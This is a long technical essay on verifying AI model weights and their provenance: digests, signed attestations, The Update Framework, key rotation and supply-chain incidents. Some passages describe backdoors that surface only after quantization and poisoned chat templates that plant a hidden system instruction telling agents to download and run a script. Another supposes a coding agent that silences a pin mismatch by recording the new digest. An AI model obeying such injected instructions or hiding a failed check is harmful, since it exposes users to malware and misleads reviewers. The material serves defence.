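2. The weights record contains a hash of the model's tensors.
3. An optional quantization record connects a smaller copy to the original.
4. The deployment record connects a running service to the weights and to a signing key.
5. The service uses that key to sign each answer, together with hashes of the question and the weights.

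The links show which earlier record each signer cited. They don't prove that training used the listed documents. The Merkle tree lets the developer prove to an auditor that a particular document was on the list, but not that the list is complete, so the developer could leave out a dataset it had no right to use.

Sharif's weights record covers only the tensors. Someone could replace the chat template or tokenizer, and the chain would still verify. Citing the digest of a complete model manifest would fix this.

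### Quantized and converted weights

Every change to a weight file gives it a new digest, even if the change has no effect on the model. Splitting one file into four leaves every weight the same, but the old pin no longer matches. Sharif's draft avoids this by hashing the tensors in a canonical order instead of hashing the files, but it doesn't define that order, so two programs could compute different hashes for the same model.

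Quantization changes the values of a model's weights. Liu and Tsai showed that outsiders can often reproduce the conversion bit for bit if they have the full build details. Sharif's quantization record contains some of these details, including a hash of the conversion program. It also lists the largest and average error in each layer, so users can reject a copy that differs too much from the original.

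These error figures could reveal a crude alteration but probably not a careful one. The draft cites an attack in which a model behaves well at full precision and badly once quantized. If the attacker prepares the original weights so that ordinary rounding brings out the bad behaviour, even an honest conversion will produce the compromised model, and it will have normal errors, be reproducible and carry valid signatures.

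A score for the original doesn't automatically apply to a quantized copy. The attestation for the 71.4% score refers to the original's digest, 5d20c9ab…, so a strict client won't accept it for a 4-bit version. Whoever distributes the copy should test it separately, preferably with the same evaluation digest so that the two scores are comparable.

Fine-tuning is easier to track when the developer distributes an adapter, a small file of changes that the software applies to the original weights during loading. The original weights keep their digest, and the adapter has its own. A statement about the combined model can then list both digests and the settings used to apply the adapter.

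### Repeating a training run

Readers can rarely check a provenance record by training the model again and comparing digests, even if they can afford the training.

Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. GPUs often add numbers in whatever order their cores finish, and a cluster with a different number of GPUs divides the work differently. These differences grow over many training steps, so two runs that nobody tampered with can produce models that behave alike but have almost no bytes in common.

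Developers can force a fixed order of operations, though this usually slows the computation. The second run also needs the same software and the same type and number of GPUs. Meeting these conditions is practical for a small model on one machine, but much harder for a run of several weeks in which machines fail and operators restart the job.

An auditor could instead repeat a short stretch of training between two saved checkpoints and confirm that the result is close to the published checkpoint. A digest can't measure closeness, because it shows only whether two files are identical. The auditor therefore has to choose how large a difference to allow, and a dishonest developer could hide small changes within that limit. For most large models, readers will have to rely on the training service's signature.

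### Secret test sets

Many benchmark owners keep their questions secret so that developers can't train on them. An owner can still commit to the questions by publishing a digest of them before the first test. If the owner later releases the questions, anyone can use the digest to check that they are the original ones.

The owner has to hash the test together with a secret random value. Suppose the test has 20 public multiple-choice questions with four options each, and only the answers are secret. There are 4²⁰ possible answer keys, or about 1.1 trillion. Without the random value, an attacker testing a billion keys per second would find the right one within about 18 minutes. If the owner publishes H(r ‖ T), where T is the test and r is a secret random 256-bit number, guessing becomes infeasible.

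The owner could cheat by committing to several tests and later revealing only the most convenient one. Recording the commitment in a public log, with the benchmark's name and version, lets others see if the owner committed to more than one.

A commitment doesn't guarantee that the questions are good, but an auditor can check a sample of them if the owner has hashed each question separately, with its own random value, and combined the hashes in a Merkle tree. After the owner publishes the root, the auditor chooses 50 questions at random, and the owner reveals them with their proofs. If 10% of the questions in a large test were faulty, the chance of finding none of them in the sample would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The owner then has to replace the revealed questions or trust the auditor to keep them secret.

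Secret tests are hardest to protect when the model runs on its developer's servers, because the evaluator has to send the questions there. The developer could store the questions and train the next model on them, and the commitment would still be valid.

### Models behind an API

A user who reaches a model through an application programming interface (API) only exchanges text with the provider's servers and has no weight file to hash. The provider can change the weights, quantize them or add hidden instructions while the model's name stays the same. Inspect's logs have a field for cases in which another model answered in place of the requested one, but this field can't reveal a substitution that the provider conceals.

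The signed answers Sharif proposes would let a user prove later what the provider sent. They wouldn't by themselves prove which model wrote the answer, because a dishonest provider could put the expensive model's hash on the cheap model's output. The draft's deployment record includes evidence from the hardware that could prevent this, but neither of the draft's verification procedures checks that evidence.

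Such evidence comes from a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that hides its memory even from the machine's owner. The processor hashes the software it loads there and signs the hash with a key the manufacturer has certified. A remote user can compare the hash with a pinned one. If the software also hashes the weights before using them, the user learns which weights are running without receiving a copy.

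*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies this to evaluations. The model's developer supplies the weights, the auditor supplies the test, and both go into the protected environment. The hardware then attests to which program ran on which inputs. Neither side has to show its files to the other, so the auditor's questions would stay secret from the developer. The paper's prototype ran common benchmarks on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta.

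Users would still have to trust the processor's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from these environments. Someone also has to inspect the evaluation program, since the hardware will sign its hash even if the program is bad. An attested score applies only to the weights that were tested, so the public service needs its own attestation with the same weights digest. Otherwise, the provider could submit one model for the audit and sell access to another.

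Without special hardware, users can only look for statistical differences in the answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared the output of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models with output from Meta's published weights, and found a measurably different distribution at 11 of them. Users of those 11 weren't getting quite the model that Meta had released, though this doesn't prove dishonesty, because a provider may have quantized the model or used different settings.

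The method requires a trusted copy of the weights for comparison, so it works best for open-weight models. For a closed model, a user can compare today's answers only with earlier answers from the same service. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that quantized models and providers that substitute a cheaper model for some requests are hard to detect from the text of the answers alone. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to each token works better, but many services don't reveal them.

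Benchmark scores are particularly poor at detecting partial substitution. If a provider sends 10% of requests to a smaller model that scores 60% instead of 80%, the average falls only to 78%. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.3 points, so a single run would often miss the change. A provider that recognised the benchmark's questions could also send all of them to the better model.

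## Replacing pins and rotating keys

Suppose the publisher of the four-file model discovers that an attacker planted a backdoor in version 1.0, and releases a clean version 1.1. The pin that protects a client from rollback also makes the client reject version 1.1 until somebody replaces the pin.

Anyone who can replace the pin can choose what the client runs, so the channel that delivers new pins becomes part of the root of trust. If pins arrive with software updates, the client depends on the key that signs those updates.

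A good update channel has to show who approved a new digest, reveal when a server is withholding one, and keep working after a key is lost or stolen. The Update Framework (TUF) does all three.

### The four roles

In The Update Framework (TUF), the client starts with a trusted root file instead of a digest. TUF's *Roles and metadata* lists four required roles, each with its own signed file. The root file gives each role's public keys and threshold, the number of those keys that must sign.

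| Role | What its file contains | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Keys and thresholds for all four roles | Continued use of a stolen key |
| Targets | Path, size and digest of each file on offer | Substituted files |
| Snapshot | Current version number of every targets file | Combinations of files from different releases |
| Timestamp | Version and digest of the latest snapshot file | Freeze attacks |

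Every file also has a version number and an expiry date. The client refuses a version lower than one it has already accepted, which prevents rollback.

To look for an update, the client downloads the small timestamp file and stops if its version hasn't changed. Otherwise it fetches the snapshot file, checks its digest against the one in the timestamp file, and then fetches the targets file. That file could list the digest of the model's manifest, and the client would check the weights against the manifest as before.

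A hostile mirror might send last month's targets file, but that file's version number wouldn't match the one listed in the snapshot file. If the mirror also sent last month's snapshot file, that file's digest wouldn't match the one listed in the timestamp file. If the mirror sent all three files from last month, the timestamp file would probably have expired.

The rollback check relies on the client's record of earlier versions. A container that starts from a clean image each time has no such record, so only the expiry dates limit how old a version a mirror can serve it. Keeping TUF's files on persistent storage solves this.

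The timestamp file's lifetime limits how long a mirror can hide an update. Morphir's *Tool release metadata v1*, a set of rules for distributing programming tools through TUF, recommends lifetimes of at most 24 hours for the timestamp file, 7 days for snapshot, 30 days for targets and 366 days for root. The example in Red Hat's *Updating The Update Framework metadata files* uses 10 days for the timestamp file and 26 weeks for the others. A mirror could therefore hide version 1.1 for up to a day under Morphir's limits and up to ten days under Red Hat's example. Some clients reuse saved files until they expire, which can cause the same delay without an attacker.

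### What a thief can do with each key

The timestamp key signs so often that operators usually keep it on an online server that signs automatically. TUF's design assumes that an attacker may steal it. In *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010) worked out what an attacker who can answer clients' requests gains by stealing each key. They called the snapshot role "release".

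| Roles whose keys the attacker has | Malicious files | Freeze attack | Mixed releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | No | Until another role's file expires | No |
| Snapshot | No | No | No |
| Targets | No | No | No |
| Timestamp and snapshot | No | Until the targets or root file expires | Yes |
| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Yes | Until the root file expires | Yes |
| Root | Yes | Yes | Yes |

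The "No" for the targets role depends on how the repository creates snapshots. A thief who has only the targets key can sign a false list of files, but clients will ignore it unless the snapshot and timestamp files refer to it. If the repository automatically adds every correctly signed list to the next snapshot, the thief only has to upload the false list. Samuel and colleagues acknowledge that the targets role may then have almost full responsibility for what clients install.

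A hub could give each publisher a separate targets role covering only that publisher's models. Samuel and colleagues tried this with PyPI, which then had just over 8,000 libraries, and gave each library its own role. The snapshot file grew to about 1.5 MB, or 460 KB after compression, and changed whenever anyone released a new version. At the same rate of roughly 190 bytes per project, a hub with two million repositories would need a file of about 375 MB. The Update Framework now lets the snapshot file omit digests and sizes, but this only reduces the problem.

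Publishers on such a hub would also depend on it to replace their keys, because the rotation procedure in The Update Framework (TUF) applies only to the root file. TAP 8, a TUF proposal, would let a publisher replace its own key without waiting for the hub, which would help most just after a key is stolen.

### Recalling a release

Removing version 1.0 from the targets file stops new downloads but doesn't affect copies that people already have. A recall therefore needs a rule in the client as well.

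Morphir gives each release one of three states: active, yanked or revoked. Clients install active releases normally. They don't choose a yanked release as the latest version, but users can still request it by its exact version number. Clients refuse to install a revoked release or to launch copies already on disk. They save the revocation so that it still applies offline, and publishers are not allowed to reverse it.

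For models, "yanked" would suit a version with a poor chat template, because a researcher may still need it to repeat an experiment. "Revoked" would suit the backdoored version 1.0. But an attacker with the keys to sign a false revocation could stop every service that obeys revocations automatically. An operator who can't accept that risk could have the client raise an alarm and let a person decide.

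### Root rotation step by step

If someone steals a targets, snapshot or timestamp key, the root keyholders sign a new root file that lists a replacement. They replace their own keys in the same way. A client whose trusted root file is version N then updates as follows:

1. It records the current time and uses it for every expiry check in this update.
2. It requests version N+1 of the root file, with a limit on the download size. If the server has no such file, it goes to step 6.
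3. It checks that a threshold of the keys listed in version N signed the new file, and that a threshold of the keys listed in version N+1 signed it too. Each key counts only once.
4. It checks that the new file's version number is exactly N+1.
5. It saves the new file as its trusted root and returns to step 2, with N now one higher.
6. It checks whether its newest root file has expired. If so, it stops and reports a possible freeze attack.
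7. If the timestamp or snapshot keys have changed, it deletes its saved timestamp and snapshot files.

Morphir's rules, which follow version 1.0.36 of the specification, require the same two thresholds and the same increase of one in the version number.

The old keys' signatures show that people the client already trusts approved the change. The new keys' signatures show that the new keyholders can sign, so a typo in a public key is less likely to lock everyone out.

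The client ignores the expiry dates of intermediate files because a machine that has been off for three years would otherwise stop at the first expired one. Step 7 undoes a fast-forward attack, in which someone with stolen keys publishes, say, version 1,000,000 of the timestamp file. The client would then reject the genuine version 58 as a rollback, so it has to discard the false version number.

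A server can still withhold the new root file. The client will then keep trusting the old keys until its root file expires, which may take a year. Under a March 2026 draft change to the specification (The Update Framework, 2026), operators would replace all timestamp keys whenever they issue a new root file. A client stuck on the old root file would then run out of valid timestamp files, usually within days, and report a problem. This wouldn't help if the attacker had also stolen the old timestamp key, because they could keep signing new timestamp files for that client.

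### A 3-of-5 threshold

Suppose five people each hold a root key and any three can sign a new root file. One of them, Ben, loses a laptop that contains his key, and the others want to replace him with Farah. Any three of the other four holders can do this without Ben or Farah, because their keys are in both the old list and the new one. Clients that accept the new file will ignore Ben's key.

If an attacker steals each key independently with probability 0.05, the probability of stealing at least three is

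10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012,

or about 1 in 860. A single key would have a 1 in 20 chance.

Keyholders can also lose keys through fire, broken hardware or forgotten passwords. If they lose three of the five, the remaining two can't sign a new root file, so normal rotation is impossible. The table assumes each key has a 5% chance of being stolen and, separately, a 5% chance of being lost.

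| Signatures required | Attacker can sign a root file | Owners can't sign a root file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

Requiring three of five keys is a reasonable choice when theft and loss are about equally likely and equally harmful. But keys are rarely independent. Sigstore's instructions for its root-key ceremony call for five keyholders, and Sigstore files their public keys under the serial numbers of their YubiKeys, a brand of small hardware device that stores keys. One flaw in that product could expose all five keys. A malicious signing program that every keyholder runs during the ceremony could do the same, as could a single employer that can pressure several of them. A 1% chance of an event that exposes every key raises the probability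 of a successful theft from 0.12% to about 1.1%.

Samuel and colleagues conclude that nobody can clearly quantify the risk to a key. The percentages are therefore better for comparing thresholds than for predicting thefts.

If the 5% chance of theft applies to each year and nobody notices the thefts, an attacker has a 32% chance of collecting three of the five keys within ten years. Replacing all five keys every year reduces that chance to about 1.2%, since the attacker must then steal three in the same year. The holders should also destroy the old private keys, because clients that haven't updated still trust them.

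A threshold works only if clients count signatures correctly. *Go-tuf Improperly handles multiple key IDs for the same public keys* (Ecosyste.ms) describes a flaw in a TUF library for Go. Before version 0.3.2, anyone able to list the same key under two identifiers could make one signature count twice. *Update TUF threshold information and editor details* (Cappos, 2026) changed the specification in January to state explicitly that a threshold must be at least 1. A threshold of zero would let a client accept a file that nobody had signed.

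### Clients that have been offline for years

A client that has missed ten rotations needs all ten root files in order. If the repository has deleted version 6, a client with version 5 can't verify version 7 unless it gets a newer root file through another trustworthy channel. TUF therefore requires repositories to keep every root file they have released.

Clients also limit how many root files they accept in one update, so that a server can't keep the update running forever. Morphir stops after 32 and prompts the user to try again. According to release notes reproduced by Safety, python-tuf, the Python version of TUF, raised its default limit to 256 because a low limit could cause trouble where the built-in root file is hard to replace. If each root file lasted 26 weeks, as in Red Hat's example, ten years would produce about 20 root files, well within both limits.

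Old software is a more likely obstacle. Sigstore distributes its public keys through TUF, and in March 2024 it changed its root file. It announced that the new file followed the latest version of the TUF specification and contained no functional changes. But the signing tool Cosign couldn't load the file in versions before 2.2.0, which came out in August 2023, and neither could Sigstore's Rust client. The Python, Java and JavaScript clients had no known problems.

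Skogman (2024) switched off a test of the Rust tool during this work because the tool didn't yet support the new key format. New versions of the Go client had the opposite problem. According to a comment in *Update Timestamp*, a later change to Sigstore's test program, they could start only from root file number 5, and starting from number 1 required a client that still understood the older key format. Keeping every root file is therefore not enough if the current software can't read the early ones.

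The files that TUF delivers can also make rotation harder. Sigstore originally gave each public key a fixed file name, such as fulcio.crt.pem, which left no obvious place for a second key during a changeover, when clients still need the old key to check signatures made with it. Sigstore solved this by adding a description to each file's entry, but Cosign took longer to adopt the new format.

### Expiry dates and Docker Content Trust

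An expiry date protects clients only if the publisher renews the file in time and the clients can receive the renewal. Docker Content Trust, a system for signing container images, failed to meet the second condition. Docker introduced it in 2015, using TUF and a server program called Notary. It was off by default, and few users switched it on.

In July 2025, Docker (2025) warned that the oldest signing certificates for its official images would begin to expire on 8 August. Docker's client never refreshed saved certificates, so Docker considered it impractical to replace the expiring ones. Downloads of official images would start to fail for users who had turned on signature checking, and Docker's workaround was to turn the checking off.

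Van Stijn wrote in *trust*, a change to Docker's command-line program, that by September the service was failing in most cases. His example ends with the error "could not validate the path to a trusted root". The images were unchanged, and users who had turned checking off could still download them.

Docker (2026) is retiring the whole system. It interrupted signing for four hours on both 14 and 15 July, and verification for four hours on 10 and 12 August, so that people who still relied on the service would notice. The shutdown is due on 8 December. Docker explains that nobody maintains the original Notary software any more and that fewer than 0.05% of Docker Hub downloads use the system. It recommends newer signing tools, and digests for users who need exactly the same image each time.

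Few people were affected, but the workaround sets a bad precedent. Users who had chosen stricter security had to abandon it because of an expiry date, not an attack. A publisher should test replacing a certificate on real clients long before the old one expires.

Expiry checks also need a correct clock. A machine whose clock is a year slow will accept timestamp files that expired up to a year ago, and a hostile mirror can freeze it for that long. If the clock is a year fast, the machine will reject every valid timestamp file. The TUF specification leaves open whether to offer a mode for machines whose clocks are known to be wrong, but such a mode would give up most of the protection against freezing. A client can at least save the time of its last successful update and refuse to continue if the clock shows an earlier time.

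### Lost keys and the end of browser pinning

HTTP Public Key Pinning (HPKP) let a website tell browsers which public keys to expect from it. The browser remembered the keys for a set period and rejected any connection whose certificates included none of them, according to the standard, which Helme quotes in *The death knell for HPKP*. Pinning was meant to stop an attacker who had tricked a certificate authority into issuing a false certificate.

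If a website pinned its keys for 60 days and then lost them, returning visitors could be locked out for up to 60 days. The owner couldn't cancel the pins, because browsers would refuse the connection that carried the correction. The standard required a backup key to prevent this, but a careless owner could lose that too.

An attacker could also use the feature against a website that had never adopted it. If they controlled the site for an hour and had a certificate browsers accepted, they could tell every visitor's browser to expect their own keys. Those browsers would then reject the site after its owner recovered it. A Chrome engineer raised both dangers in Mozilla's bug tracker and described adoption as infinitesimal.

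On 27 October 2017, *Intent To Deprecate And Remove* (Palmer, 2017) announced Chrome's plan to drop the feature and proposed May 2018 for the removal. Chrome removed it in version 72, in early 2019, citing low adoption and the risks of lockout and hostile pinning. In November 2019, *intent to unship* (Keeler, 2019) announced the same plan for Firefox.

HPKP failed partly because the server set the pins and a mistake couldn't be fixed until they expired. Hostile pinning isn't possible when users get digests from somewhere other than the server, but it is when a download tool saves the first digest it receives from a hub. If that digest were false, the tool would reject the genuine model later. The user can delete a bad pin by hand, but only if the tool makes clear where the pin is and how it got there.

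Model publishers also risk lockout. If a client contains only one public key and the publisher loses the matching private key, the client will reject every new release. Requiring signatures from only some of several keys, or storing a spare key in another building, prevents this with little extra work.

### Signatures from a revoked key

Suppose a thief copies a publisher's key on 1 March and the publisher notices on 1 June. An ordinary signature contains no date that a client can trust, because the thief can choose any date when signing. If clients stop accepting the key, they also reject every genuine model the publisher signed before March, but if they keep accepting it, they may accept the thief's files.

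Samuel and colleagues describe two Linux distributions that faced versions of this problem in August 2008. An intruder broke into the server that Fedora used for signing. Fedora then sent users a new key in a package signed with the old one, although an attacker with the old key could have done the same. At Red Hat, an intruder got malicious versions of OpenSSH, a remote-login program, signed with the company's key. Red Hat believed that special hardware had kept the key safe, but it had no secure way to make clients reject the key or the signed packages.

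TUF separates the files from the signatures more cleanly. If the targets key is stolen, the root keyholders replace it, and the publisher signs the list of files again with the new key. The weights and their digests don't change, so nobody has to download the models again. The publisher needs its own record of the correct digests from before the theft, or it might re-sign something the thief had added.

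With Sigstore's public log, clients can instead keep accepting signatures that have a log entry from before 1 March. That works only if the publisher can tell when the theft happened. If the earliest possible date is uncertain, re-signing everything is safer.

### Air-gapped clusters

An air-gapped cluster has no connection to outside networks, so staff carry new models in on disks. If they do this once a month, a timestamp file with a 24-hour lifetime will expire long before the next delivery. Staff may be tempted to set the cluster's clock back or disable the expiry check.

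Running TUF on a connected machine at the border would be better. That machine checks the latest root, timestamp, snapshot and targets files, then downloads the model and verifies it. Staff then carry in the files and the manifest's digest, which the cluster uses as an ordinary pin. The cluster doesn't need an accurate clock, but it must trust the border machine and the people who carry the disks.

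Morphir has a similar rule for installed tools. When offline, its client checks an installed release's files against saved digests before launching it, without reading any TUF files. Expired TUF files block new installations from a repository but not the use of existing ones.

With monthly deliveries, the cluster could run a backdoored model for a month after the publisher withdrew it. A list of revoked digests is tiny, so staff could bring it in weekly even if new models arrive less often. A large organisation could also run its own TUF repository inside the cluster, with its own keys and longer lifetimes, but it would then have to manage those keys.

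### An archived model in ten years

Someone who archives a model in 2026 may want to show in 2036 that its bytes haven't changed. A SHA-256 digest of the manifest suits this well because checking it requires no server, key or clock. The archivist should keep copies of the digest in several places that no single person controls.

Showing who published the model is harder. By 2036 all TUF files from 2026 will have expired, so a normal client will reject them. The archivist would have to check them as if it were still 2026. This would require evidence of the date, such as an entry in a public log, and the public key the log used then. The archive should therefore include the signatures, all the root files, the log's proof and a copy of the checking program.

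The signing service may also have closed. Docker Content Trust, for example, will have lasted about eleven years. Docker can't create replacement signatures for other publishers, so after 8 December, people with archived images will have only the material they saved. Anyone who depends on one of these signatures should verify it now and record the image's digest with the result.

Cryptography may also weaken over time. If researchers find serious flaws in SHA-256, an archivist can recompute the digests with a newer function, but this is safe only before someone learns to forge files that match the old digests.

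### Whether TUF is worth the complexity

The strongest evidence against TUF is its record in practice. Hardly anyone used Docker Content Trust. The developers of the Go library decided to replace their code with a simpler version, and go-tuf's *Releases* describes the old code as having long been hard to maintain and contribute to. The library had also miscounted signatures, a kind of mistake that extra rules make more likely.

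Two programs can both be correct and still be incompatible. Morphir formats the text of a signed file slightly differently from TUF's reference software before checking the signature, so it rejects some files signed with the reference software. A small team that gets such a detail wrong may lock out its own users. For most models, this is more likely than a freeze attack.

Supporters of TUF can reply that its complexity comes from the task. Petrov (2026) describes setting up a private Sigstore service. Signing worked, but every machine that checked signatures needed a file with the service's keys and certificates, and signing required a second configuration file. Copying these files by hand was inconvenient and would get worse as keys, certificates and addresses changed, so Petrov turned to TUF. A team that wrote its own replacement would soon need version numbers, expiry dates and a way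 to change keys, and would probably make mistakes that TUF's developers have already fixed.

Teams can also use only part of TUF. If one person signs everything, the snapshot role adds little. Thomson Reuters (2026) runs a TUF repository in which one named person signs the root and targets files and an online key signs the rest. This setup is simple and still protects against freezing and rollback, but anyone who steals that person's key controls the repository.

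The reply is convincing for a model hub, a signing service or a publisher with many clients it can't reach directly. It is much weaker for a laboratory that uses five models. That laboratory can keep its pins in a repository, have two people approve each change, and ask someone to read the publishers' security notices every week. This amounts to a two-person threshold with a weekly check for updates, and needs no new software. The arrangement fails if nobody reads the notices, and unlike a TUF client, the laboratory's software won't raise an error when that happens.

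## When the root of trust itself is wrong

A laboratory that keeps its own pins still has to get the first ones from somewhere. If the first digest or key came from an attacker, the attacker's files pass every later check and the client loads them.

### The first pin was wrong

Many people download a file once, record its digest and reject anything different afterwards. Security engineers call this trust on first use. SSH, the usual program for logging in to remote machines, likewise saves a server's public key on the first connection and warns the user if the key later changes.

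Pinning the digest from the first download limits when an attack can succeed. Suppose an intruder serves altered weights from a hub for two days in a year. A client that downloads the latest files every morning will receive them. A client that downloads once, on a random day, has a 2 in 365 chance of receiving them, or about 0.5%. But if it does, it keeps the altered weights and rejects the genuine ones after the hub restores them.

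Trust on first use doesn't help a user who starts at the wrong repository. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes an impostor repository that appeared within weeks. It used the same model name under a different account and copied OpenAI's description almost word for word. Its instructions differed only in telling users to run a script. On Windows, the script installed a program that stole saved passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

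Anyone who pinned this repository would have seen every later download pass the check. The pin also didn't cover the script's commands, which the script fetched from a public text-sharing site, so the attacker could change what the script did without changing the repository. The function responsible was named `_verify_checksum_integrity`, and it began by turning off verification of the server's TLS certificate.

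The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer believes these numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two automatic patterns, so nobody can infer the number of victims from the counters.

Popularity is easy to fake elsewhere too. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that accounts in a November 2026 campaign traded about 340,000 GitHub stars among themselves, roughly 200 per repository. Most of the campaign's Hugging Face accounts were created the previous year, so an account's age is also poor evidence that it can be trusted.

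The best defence is to reach the repository through a link on the publisher's own website, which takes about a minute. A signature helps only if the user already knows to check for OpenAI's identity, since the impostor could have signed the files with its own.

Saved digests become useful again once someone discovers the attack. HiddenLayer published the SHA-256 digests of the malicious files, so a company that keeps a manifest of every download can check it for those digests in seconds. A company without one has to search its disks, and someone may already have deleted the files.

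### The publisher was malicious

On 26 November 2026 a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five with malicious files in GGUF, the format of most quantized models. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports 2,428 downloads by the following day. The title overstates the harm, because Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, and the downloaded files did nothing until a user or an AI agent ran a command.

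An account called Mir2k had published two of the models. Each file had a Windows program after the weights that would give an attacker remote control of the computer. Model loaders never read that part of the file, so loading the model did not run the program. Days after the upload, the account rewrote the chat templates so that the models would begin every answer with a command. If a user ran that command, it would extract the hidden program and start it.

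The other three models came from an account called timdedid and targeted AI agents. When a user's message contained a trigger phrase, the template added a false system instruction that told the agent to download and run a script. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the phrase was "What is", which people type often. The added text never appeared in the chat window.

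If Mir2k had signed both releases, the signatures would have been valid and would have correctly shown that Mir2k published the files and that no mirror had altered them. Keyless signing would also have left a log entry with an account name, which might have helped an investigator, but attackers can open new accounts for free.

A pin would have helped some users by accident. ThreatRoundup notes that copies of the Mir2k models from before 26 November contain the hidden program but not the command that starts it. The later version had a new chat template, which is stored in the GGUF file, so its digest changed and a client pinned to an earlier copy would have rejected it. The hidden program would still have been on that client's disk, and its owner might have accepted the new version as a routine template fix. The tensor-only hash in Sharif's draft would not have detected the program or the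 new template.

Using the safetensors format can prevent half of this attack. Its loader rejects any file that the declared tensors don't fill exactly, so an attacker can't append a program to it. Models in that format still have a chat template, usually in a separate file, and an attacker can poison it in the same way.

Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the download count had reached 2,807 on the 28th, so 379 downloads came after Düzgün's count. Researchers fetching samples may account for some of these. A client that checked a list of revoked digests would have refused the files as soon as somebody added their digests to it.

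Digests also exposed a copy on another service. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) describes fetching the manifest of a timdedid model from Ollama's library on 29 November. The SHA-256 digest in the manifest matched the malicious file in Düzgün's analysis, so KIberblick could identify the copy without downloading it, though this method finds only exact copies. Ollama's page showed 173 downloads.

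An intruder who takes over an honest publisher's account, as happened to LiteLLM, is more dangerous than an unknown publisher because users already trust the account. Recovery is easier, though, because the real owner still has the original files, can identify the false release and can publish a correction. Requiring two people to approve each release means an intruder must compromise both of them, but it would not stop Mir2k, who would have held both keys.

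### The client or its pins were altered

An attacker who can edit the expected digest doesn't need to forge anything. In a lock file, for example, they can replace a package's address and digest together, and the installer will accept the malicious package as verified. A routine update can change dozens of digests at once, so a reviewer is unlikely to notice one that doesn't belong. Unless the attacker can also rewrite the Git history, it usually provides good evidence afterwards, because it records which account made each change.

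An intruder in the build system leaves less evidence. They can replace a file after the check, or remove the check itself, without changing the source repository. The team can detect this by building the same source on a separate machine and comparing the digests of the two builds.

Coding agents add more accounts that can change pins. Suppose a team lets an agent update dependencies and asks it to fix a build that fails because a package no longer matches its pin. The agent can remove the error by recording the new digest, and the tests may all pass. It would be unwise to expect the agent to investigate first, given how assistants behaved in the installation trials described earlier. If the agent runs on a model like timdedid's, the model's chat template could also contain an instruction to change the pin.

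The agent should therefore be able to propose a change to a pin but not approve it. Its credentials shouldn't let it alter the lock files, the checking program or the rules that require a review. The review rules are easy to forget, but an agent that can edit them can approve any change.

Since a reviewer can't judge a digest by looking at it, a separate program with its own credentials should download each changed file over another network and recompute the digest. It can also sort the changes by risk. A new digest is normal for a new version, but if the file's name and version haven't changed, the update should stop until a person has found out why. A team with twenty updates a week might spend an hour or two on this, mostly on harmless changes.

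The client that checks the digests can itself be compromised. In 1984, Ken Thompson described a compiler that put a backdoor into the login program and into every new copy of the compiler, even though the source code of both looked clean. Reviewing the client's source code is therefore not enough to show that the running client is safe.

Reproducible builds address part of this problem. Several people compile the same source code separately and compare the digests of the resulting programs. If an intruder has altered only one builder's machine, that builder's digest will differ from the others. The comparison won't reveal a flaw in the source code or in a compiler that all the builders share. Developers also have to remove every source of variation between builds, which can take a long time for a large project.

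Measured software gives evidence about a particular machine. When the machine starts, a security chip holds a fixed value m₀. Before each program runs, the program that loads it sends its digest to the chip, which computes

mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(programᵢ)).

Software can add to this sequence but can't set the value directly. If somebody has altered the third program, the value changes at that step, and later programs can't change it back without breaking the hash function. A server can send a fresh random number, ask the chip to sign the number together with the final value, and release the weights only if the value matches a pinned one.

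Every legitimate update changes the final value, so the operator has to maintain a list of acceptable values. The measurement also covers each program only as it was when it loaded, so the value stays the same if an attacker later exploits a flaw in the running client.

### The signing authority failed

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, a company that browsers trusted to say which public key belonged to which website. In July 2011 an intruder used its systems to issue more than 500 false certificates, including one valid for all of Google's sites. Somebody then used the Google certificate to intercept connections from around 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran.

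DigiNotar noticed the intrusion in July and revoked the false certificates it knew about, but it didn't warn the browser makers. The interception became public at the end of August because Google had built pins for its own keys into Chrome. Chrome rejected the false certificate, which other browsers accepted, and a user in Iran asked about the warning on a Google help forum.

Investigators couldn't produce a complete list of the false certificates because the intruder had tampered with the logs. The browser makers therefore had to reject everything DigiNotar had signed, including the genuine certificates on many Dutch government websites. Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands by a week at the government's request, to give those websites time to replace their certificates. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September.

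In 2023 intruders whom Microsoft linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login tokens and read email at more than twenty organisations, including the US State Department. The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had planned to retire it in 2021. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board reported in 2024 that Microsoft still didn't know how the intruders had obtained it. The State Department detected the intrusion because it had detailed mail logs and had written its own alert for unusual access.

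Those forged tokens gave access to mailboxes, but a similar theft from one of Sigstore's login providers would let intruders sign models under a publisher's name.

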